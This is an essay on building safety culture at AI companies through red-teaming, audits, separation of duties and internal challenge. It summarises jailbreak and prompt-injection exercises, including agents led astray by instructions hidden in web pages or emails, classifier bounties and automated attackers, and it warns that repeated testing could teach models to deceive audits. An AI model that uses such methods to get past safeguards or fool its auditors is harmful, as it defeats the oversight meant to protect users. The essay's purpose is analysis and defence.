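# Red-teaming, independent audits and internal challenge as means to a safety culture in AI companies

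## What a safety culture is and how outside and inside checks might build one

An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that govern how it treats danger when safety competes with speed or profit. The idea began in nuclear power and spread to aviation, railways, shipping and other hazardous industries. Researchers now apply it to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

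AI companies try to catch their own dangerous mistakes by paying people to attack their systems, letting outsiders examine their claims and giving staff ways to contest decisions. Outside checking grew quickly in 2026. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors will presumably find some faults, but it is less clear that they will change how these companies behave when nobody is checking.

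### The idea after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The panel first used it in 1986, without defining it, in its report on the review meeting that followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The panel's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4), published by the IAEA in 1991, defines it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes", in organisations and the people who work for them, that makes nuclear safety an "overriding priority" and gets safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

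Chernobyl shows what the panel had in mind. According to the psychologist James Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the reactor exploded during an electrical experiment meant to make it safer. A nuclear safety committee in Moscow had known of the plan since January, three months earlier, and did nothing. Reason quotes a Soviet nuclear engineer, Medvedev, who explained that for 35 years nobody told power stations about accidents elsewhere, so nobody learned from them.

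The panel described a safety culture as having two parts, a framework that managers set up and the attitude of staff in responding to it. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so the panel drew up questions about its visible signs, such as whether managers can name changes that came out of a safety review, whether junior staff can take a concern straight to the plant manager, and how people react to an audit of their own work. The panel expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, and warned that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically".

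Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called the IAEA definition a "motherhood" statement because it names an ideal but not the means of reaching it. In his own account, the people closest to a hazard must report their errors and near misses, which they will do only if they trust the organisation to tell an honest mistake from recklessness. Managers must draw the right lessons from these reports and act on them. In an emergency, authority has to pass to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank. Reason calls the result an informed culture and treats it as more or less the same as a safety culture.

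Reason's best evidence comes from aviation. NASA collects incident reports from pilots, and the US aviation regulator waives penalties for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, provided that it involved no crime or accident and the pilot has a clean recent record. The scheme began with about 400 reports a month and had passed 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, which promised not to discipline crews for reporting except in rare cases, the filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. More reports and fewer serious ones are what one would hope to see, but Reason does not compare British Airways with an airline that lacked such a scheme. Across the industry, passengers on the most dangerous airlines in 1995 ran 42 times the risk of those on the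 safest. Reason attributes most of that gap to culture, but this is a judgement, because he does not measure the effects of culture and money separately.

### The checks and their names

A red team is a group that attacks a system or plan to find its faults before others do. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, cite the red-teaming of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI planned an evaluation in which staff would privately train a model further towards dangerous uses to learn how capable it could become.

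An audit is broader than red-teaming. The auditor examines a company's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The nearest current example appears in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, meaning how far the models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI calls these assessments, and they are audits only if the assessors work to stated criteria and report a conclusion. The term "audit" is used loosely, and Manheim and colleagues count red-teaming as a form of auditing. It seems useful to distinguish the two, because a red team can find faults in a model without anyone judging whether the company kept its promises.

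A challenge process is a standing procedure that lets people contest a decision and guarantees them an answer. Anthropic has at least part of one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades and compares companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously to an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and to protect them from retaliation. A right to report does not by itself guarantee a reply. Anthropic's policy also contains an example of separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that nobody both does the work and certifies it. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to members of the board.

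### Four ways a check could change habits

A company's products may become safer when a checker finds faults and an engineer fixes them, but this is not enough to change the company's habits.

Finding a fault can change what people believe about their own system. Reason describes "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers or managers build in without noticing and that may go unnoticed for years until a regulator, an internal audit or an accident exposes them. Where accidents are rare, people who see no problems assume there are none, and a check that finds a serious weakness can correct them without the harm of an accident. But finding a weakness does not ensure that anyone fixes it. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the Singapore office's accounts. The bank's treasurer later explained that there had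 always been something more pressing to do.

People also work differently when they expect someone to check their work. An engineer who knows that an outsider will read the test records has an incentive to run the tests properly, and the habit may outlast the inspection. Reason thinks cultures generally change this way, because it is hard to argue adults out of their attitudes, but "acting and doing" can lead to "thinking and believing". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the same effect as a difficulty for auditors, who may see only the behaviour that people put on for the audit. Reason gives an extreme example from the Victorian Royal Navy, where officers won promotion for shiny ships and crews filed and rubbed the watertight doors so much that they no longer kept water out.

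An AI system being tested may adapt too. Manheim and colleagues warn that a company that repeatedly tests a model against simple audits could end up teaching it to deceive those audits.

Regular checks can also make bad news ordinary, because a list of faults stops being a scandal when a red team delivers one every month. The IAEA panel wanted managers to treat errors mainly as "a source of experience", to avoid punishments that push people into concealment, and to keep outside reviews from looking like a "punitive search for shortcomings". Reason adds that whoever collects reports should not also hand out punishments. Manheim and colleagues take a harder line and want auditors to report a safety failure even if the company fixed it before release, and to be suspicious of any company whose own monitoring caught nothing before the auditors arrived. But engineers who expect a published audit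 to describe their mistakes have a reason to keep quiet about them. The aviation schemes suggest that auditors could reduce this problem by publishing the fault without the engineer's name.

A duty to answer findings in writing mostly affects managers. When a checker recorded a finding, a named manager would have to state by a certain date whether the company will fix it, accept the risk or dispute the finding. The manager could still decide that other work is more pressing, but would have to sign that decision. Every complex system has gaps that nobody has noticed, so Reason distinguishes good cultures from bad ones by what the organisation does about the gaps it knows of. Manheim and colleagues would have auditors look for the records such a duty produces, including registers of known risks, accounts of what staff did about each one, and a clear procedure for halting training when someone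 raises a concern. Written answers can be empty, which is why the IAEA panel asked whether managers could point to anything that had changed.

### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, and his colleagues accept in their paper on audit standards boards that audits can help to secure a safety culture. But they argue that an audit does not reduce risk by itself, and that much of its value depends on how the people being audited respond. Staff who see the auditor as an enemy or a nuisance will hide problems or make the smallest fix that will pass, while staff who already care about safety will work the findings into their plans. Manheim and his colleagues conclude that auditors can expect "grudging compliance" at best until AI developers make safety one of their own goals.

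Nuclear operators and airlines have a commercial reason to care about safety, since a safety failure is also a business failure. Manheim argued in 2023 that AI companies lack this support for a safety culture and several others. People in AI do not largely agree about what can go wrong, as people in the older industries do. Pilots and reactor operators work beside the hazard, whereas most of the risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. Checklists and drills help maintain a safety culture in a cockpit, but few AI risks can be practised for in this way. AI companies also took their norms from universities, where few researchers think about the dangers of their own work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that the inner workings of AI systems are hard to understand and that what counts as "safe" may be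 ambiguous.

This comparison makes nuclear power look somewhat better than its record. The operators at Chernobyl worked beside the hazard and had every reason to fear it, yet their industry hid its accidents for decades. So proximity to danger is not enough to produce a safety culture, and it may matter less than Manheim supposes. History also suggests that checks can come before employers value safety. *Auditing of AI* (2024) traces workplace safety audits to the period when workers formed unions and demanded better conditions, and audits became one way to hold employers to account. But those auditors had the backing of unions, certifying bodies and eventually government agencies, and the paper holds that no audit is stronger than the institutions that back it. AI auditors have much less institutional backing so far.

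### Whether checks create the culture or only reveal it

People disagree about whether checks create a safety culture or only reveal whether a company has one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), an essay on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, doubts that checks can create one. It cites the scholar Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. On this view, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, and no procedure can replace it. Reason's position is fairly close to this, although the word "engineering" in his title suggests otherwise. He concedes that a company can have every component of a safety culture and still lack the culture, and maintains only that it must have the components first.

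Much policy depends on whether checks create a safety culture or only reveal one. If they create it, a regulator should impose them first on the company that cares least about safety. If they only reveal it, that company will produce good paperwork and carry on as before, and the benefit will go to outsiders, who learn which companies not to trust.

Comparing companies will not settle whether checks build a safety culture, because the companies that invite checks may be those that already cared about safety. It is more useful to compare the same company before and after it introduces them. Scores for written policies are a poor measure of culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 50% and Google DeepMind 10% for risk culture, but it grades what the companies' frameworks promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge whether a company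 actively looks for hidden faults, and describes a progression from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial up to "generative" ones. An auditor would need to see much of a company's daily work to place it on that scale.

Frontier AI companies are hard to check from outside. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI developers reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for anyone to verify their claims. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. The products also change faster than the standards for checking them. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through two new underlying models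 and gained image generation in less than a year. The model that most needs checking may also be unreleased. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats use inside the company as a separate stage from public release, so employees can be working with a model that no outsider can test without an invitation.

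## Dividing duties so that nobody certifies their own work

Until a company brings in outsiders, its own staff do all the checking, so it matters a great deal who does which part. Accountants have long known not to let the clerk who signs the cheques also balance the books. Barings let one employee, Nick Leeson, run both its trading in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses for more than two years, and managers in London never got round to investigating the missing millions.

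AI companies face a similar problem with every model. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has written two papers on how they might divide the work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out that the people who build a model often also run the evaluations during its training. They have strong reasons to finish quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to.

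### Seven duties in one release

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield, is about to release a model named Heron and fears that criminals will use it to break into computer networks. Its staff have seven duties, in this order:

1. Set the danger threshold. Heron will need extra safeguards if it can break into at least four of ten simulated company networks.
2. Build the model.
3. Design the test, which means choosing the ten networks, the tools and the time limit.
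4. Run the test.
5. Score it, by ruling on which attempts count as break-ins.
6. Decide on release.
7. Check that everyone followed the procedure.

Suppose also that Heron would break into five networks if it were properly tested. The table shows how Larkfield could miss or ignore the danger if one team held two of the duties.

| Duties in the same hands | How the danger gets past Larkfield |
|---|---|
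| Threshold and building | The builders expect a strong model, so they set the threshold at six networks. |
| Threshold and test design | The team picks such well-defended networks that four break-ins would mean a far more dangerous model than the company had in mind. |
| Threshold and running | After five break-ins, the testers raise the threshold to six and present it as the original figure. |
| Threshold and scoring | With the results in hand, the team decides that a "break-in" means control of the whole network, and two of the five no longer count. |
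| Threshold and release | An executive who wants to launch raises the threshold to six and calls it a policy update. |
| Threshold and procedure check | The team sets the threshold late, at six, once early results are in, and certifies that it met the deadline. |
| Building and test design | The builders choose attacks that they have already trained Heron to refuse. |
| Building and running | The builders test an earlier, weaker version of Heron, which breaks into three networks. |
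| Building and scoring | The builders put two of the break-ins down to luck. |
| Building and release | The head of the project has promised a launch date and judges five break-ins acceptable. |
| Building and procedure check | The builders train Heron further after it passes, then certify that the tested version is the one on sale. |
| Test design and running | A bug cuts off two of the networks. The designers trust their own set-up and record two failed attacks. |
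| Test design and scoring | The scoring script recognises only the route that its authors expected and misses two break-ins by other routes. |
| Test design and release | The executive who will decide allows one hour per network, too little for two of the attacks. |
| Test design and procedure check | Staff run a weak test exactly as written. The checkers wrote it, so they do not ask whether it measures the danger. |
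| Running and scoring | The testers discard two break-ins as technical faults, and nobody else reads the logs. |
| Running and release | The executive stops the test after seven networks and three break-ins, because three is low enough to launch. |
| Running and procedure check | The testers run out of time, try seven networks and certify that they tried ten. |
| Scoring and release | Two break-ins are borderline. The executive needs a launch on Friday and marks both as failures. |
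| Scoring and procedure check | The scorers miscount, then check the count by the same method. |
| Release and procedure check | The executive approves the launch before the score arrives and later certifies that the score came first. |

Many of these errors can happen without dishonesty, as when designers miss their own bug or scorers miscount. Some combinations of duties are riskier than others. A small company could probably let the same people design and run the test if somebody else read the logs. Letting the executive who approves the launch also check the procedure is much more dangerous, because that executive has a reason to overlook everyone else's mistakes.

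### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and banks in particular, divide such duties using the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it. The first line consists of the people who make the product and manage its risks, from research leads up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. The second line, made up of risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors.

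At Larkfield, the first line would build Heron and could run the tests. Risk staff would propose the threshold and review the scores, and internal auditors would check the procedure. The chief executive could still decide whether to release Heron, and the board could overrule that decision.

Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. Schuett's model gives the board two separate sources of information. A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the risk officer. Schuett advises AI companies generally not to give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because those teams rarely see managing risk as their job.

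In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence comes from a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, and it concerns internal audit alone. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but passing an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

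### What internal auditors would examine

In 2022, as far as Schuett could tell from public documents, the internal auditors at big technology companies mostly neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller AI laboratories had no internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what such auditors would examine, who would employ them and how often they would carry out audits.

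Auditors can examine an AI company at three levels. Model auditors would ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do. Auditors of the surrounding systems would check access controls, usage monitoring and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Governance auditors would ask whether the right people made each release decision with the right information. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what is happening on the company's computers. Equifax, the credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but its staff still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

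The board would give the auditors their mandate and approve a plan of audits, usually for the next 12 months. An annual cycle suits governance but is too slow for models, since companies release major ones roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing the riskiest areas more often and conducting rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. They favour a head of audit on the company's payroll who brings in outside specialists. Employees know how the work is done in practice and can see secrets that the company would not share outside, while the specialists bring skill and some credibility. Anyone who moves from a safety team into audit should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

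Schuett would also have internal auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased readings. This seems especially useful when a company has promised to pause work if its safeguards prove inadequate, because everyone involved then has a strong reason to find them adequate, and minutes written afterwards will not show how hard anyone argued. But Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

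### Effective challenge

US bank supervisors addressed the same problem in the statistical models that banks use to set prices and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It said that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer needs a reason to object, enough skill to object well and enough authority that the builders have to respond. Skilled reviewers lack the right incentive if their bonuses depend on the launch. An outside professor may have both the incentive and the skill but still lack influence because nobody has to answer the professor's memo.

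On April 17, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance that some writers on AI cite. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge and says that those who provide it should have expertise, "sufficient independence" and the standing to bring about change. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which are the main products of frontier companies. Effective challenge is therefore a useful test for an AI company's arrangements, but no bank rule requires even banks to apply it to chatbots.

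### Who decides at the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers back to these rules.

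The advisory group's members may well have the competence for effective challenge, but their independence looks weak. The company's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group also holds several of Larkfield's duties at once. It reviews proposed changes to the framework that contains the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed one and, with the head of the safety organisation, oversees whether the company follows the framework. Lawyers also review compliance, but the legal department oversees updates to the 2026 framework and chooses the factors for its yearly assessment. Neither the group nor the legal department is equivalent to an internal auditor who reports to the board.

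The testers' place in OpenAI changed during 2026. In July, the chief research officer told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told the technology site TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these subjects. If the July arrangement still stands, Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research, so the builders and their testers would share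 a manager two levels up.

Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a release could go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the directors. Either could in principle refuse to approve a release. But the officer who approved releases also received staff reports of policy breaches, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Schuett's scheme puts a chief scientist in the first line, among the people whose work needs checking.

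Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes risk reports in which the company must explain its reasons for going ahead. The board and the trust must approve if those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because "our competitors are doing it too" is the easiest excuse for a company in a race to believe. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has rules for selecting outside reviewers of these reports and for what they can see.

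Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, corporate governance bodies approve the plan for any model that approaches a danger threshold. The framework names three that might do so: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider cannot easily tell from this who could stop a release over the chief executive's objections. DeepMind is clearer about separating testers from builders. Before release, a team outside the model's development runs what the company calls assurance evaluations and keeps its prompts from the developers, so they cannot train a model to handle those particular prompts.

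All three companies leave the release decision with management, as is normal in other industries. They differ more in what happens when the advice is unfavorable. OpenAI's leadership can go ahead against its advisers' recommendation, subject to the board. Anthropic's 2025 rules required two people to agree, and its newer rules involve the board and the trust for one kind of argument. None of the three appears to have testers who report to the board.

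### Columbia and the 737 MAX

NASA had a safety organisation when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam.

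The shuttle programme's managers answered for cost and schedule, and they could also waive technical requirements. The programme provided much of the funding for the safety staff who were supposed to challenge it. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, so managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers had to prove that Columbia was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

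The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, grant every waiver, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify separately that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The people who decided whether to launch would then no longer set the standard for launching, as they still would if NASA only added another inspector inside the programme.

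Boeing separated design from certification on paper. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft maker's employees certify designs on the agency's behalf, and Boeing employees did this for parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings.

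The US House transport committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA and exercised its authority knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve each new representative.

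### The case for keeping testers close

The FAA delegated the work partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than its own staff did. The same reasoning counts against separating testers from builders at an AI company. A tester who works beside the builders hears about a strange result the day it happens, knows which model version is which and can get the training changed before anyone writes a report. Schuett summarises critics of the three lines model, who say that risk staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line and may not realise they see only what it chooses to show them. The Federal Reserve's new guidance also puts the rigour of a review above the organisational structure around it. OpenAI could defend its combined research and safety post on these grounds.

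Columbia and the 737 MAX suggest that keeping safety staff close to the work is not enough. NASA's safety staff sat in the meetings about the foam and said little. Boeing's representatives knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated fault. In both organisations, the people who should have objected had the information but depended on the managers they would have had to oppose. But these are two disasters that led to famous inquiries. When isolated testers miss something because nobody tells them anything, the failure may never attract an inquiry, so the record probably makes separation look better than it is.

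A company can restore much of what testers lose when they are separated from the builders by guaranteeing them access to the models and logs, hiring some of them from among the builders after a waiting period, and requiring a written answer to their findings. Making testers independent of the manager who decides on promotions is much harder. The seven duties also differ in how much they need a builder's knowledge. Builders often know where a model is weak and should help design the tests, as long as others add questions that the builders never see. Setting the threshold and scoring the results need less of that knowledge and give builders more temptation to favor their own work. A company that can make only one change should probably assign the procedure check to someone who reports to the board, because that person can tell the directors which of the other duties have still not been separated.

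## Running a red-team exercise and reading its results

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which the red pieces represented the enemy. An AI company that runs a red-team exercise chooses which harm to look for and which attacker to imitate. It picks a team, sets the team's access and time, and agrees how to grade the findings. The team attacks and reports, the builders fix the faults, and somebody tests again.

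### Choosing the harm and the people

Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, feared that criminals would use its model Heron to break into networks. Many real exercises start with a much less specific fear, which has the advantage that attackers may find harms nobody thought to list.

Anthropic took the loose approach in one of the first large exercises on language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with four kinds of safety treatment, and the workers did not know which one they faced. At each turn a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The company collected 38,961 attacks. Among models trained on human feedback,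 larger ones were harder to break. Models that drafted 16 replies and offered only the least harmful were the hardest to break overall, though often because they dodged the question.

The crowd's work was uneven. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few of them, who were paid per task, repeatedly sent the same request with a word changed. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on the models' ability to write computer code, although the training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the released data. Success was also hard to define. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original attackers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

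In-house staff can start at once and know where a system is weak. But Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, suspect that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team might recommend it but lack the power to block it. Hired experts are worth their fees when judging an answer takes special knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge whether a drug recipe would work.

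Opening a red-team exercise to the public brings in more attackers and more variety. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming contests, let nearly 2,000 people attack AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a shopping site. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's design and results. Participants tried to make 22 anonymous models break a rule in each of 44 simulated jobs. Automated judges assessed each attempt, and government experts heard appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded speed and first breaks as well as quantity, which probably discouraged the sort of repetition that Anthropic had paid for.

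The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and some 62,000 succeeded. They repeatedly got every model to commit every type of misconduct. Direct requests worked in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or an email, worked in 27.1%. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest, and most models broke nearly all of their rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. These models dated from early 2025. In June 2026, Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for hidden instructions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model.

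A government institute has no product to sell and can use the same methods on several companies' models. This lets the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, track how much harder it is becoming to get round safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to get round their safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request. Effort is a better measure than whether the safeguards failed, since nearly every model's safeguards fail eventually. But the institute usually has only as much time for testing as a company's launch date allows.

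Automated attackers can keep searching long after human testers would lose interest. OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time looking for ways round the safeguards of GPT-5.6. Outsiders can use automated attackers too. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence generated hundreds of thousands of attempts against three Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Such a search covers known families of attack very thoroughly, but I would not expect it to replace people who think of new ones.

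### When rivals test each other

A rival company can test a model as skilfully as an in-house team but does not want the product to succeed. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

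OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models protected secret instructions about as well as OpenAI's best models, but jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) worked on them more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to tempt a model into inventing facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), it found o3 the most robust and the other three more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

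These scores do not support a ranking, and OpenAI warned against using them for one. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations its red team had devised against its own models, so Claude's high score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks designed for Claude. In another, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

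OpenAI said the exercise mostly confirmed its existing priorities, though it valued some scenarios outside its usual range, such as tests of whistleblowing. No release depended on the outcome. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. Each company also knew that the other was writing a report about it, which gave both a reason to be polite. The exchange still shows that two rivals can test each other's models without much trouble, and OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run.

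### Access and time

The fullest recent example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted partners. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking or biological weapons. The red teams had to get past the hacking classifiers. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would mean the safeguards had held, not that the model lacked the skill.

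Several groups attacked Fable 5 itself, or the older Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards. Anthropic published these results:

| Attackers | Target | Effort | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
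| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt one attack, about five on another | One working attack on a Firefox flaw, plus some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | Nothing |

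The safeguards looked unbreakable in the private bounty but weak in the institute's first afternoon of testing. Much of the difference probably comes from access. Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty hunters could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, while the institute combined manual and automated methods with help from cybersecurity experts. Anthropic's own attacker could rewind, and it completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards, so 5% is a real improvement.

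Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts. They did hold against long, complete attacks, at least in the time allowed, but lasted only a few hours for single questions. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Short sessions also change what people look for. In the older exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, while some expert exercises ran for six or seven months. Testers need to know which model they are testing. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who could not easily tell which model had answered.

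### Agreeing beforehand what counts as serious

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

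Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was minor because every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The government had evidently taken it more seriously. The industry had no accepted severity scale that either side could appeal to.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners that include Amazon. It grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Assessors can use their judgement to raise the total but not to lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors, so the score for the same behaviour can fall as those tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a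 notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

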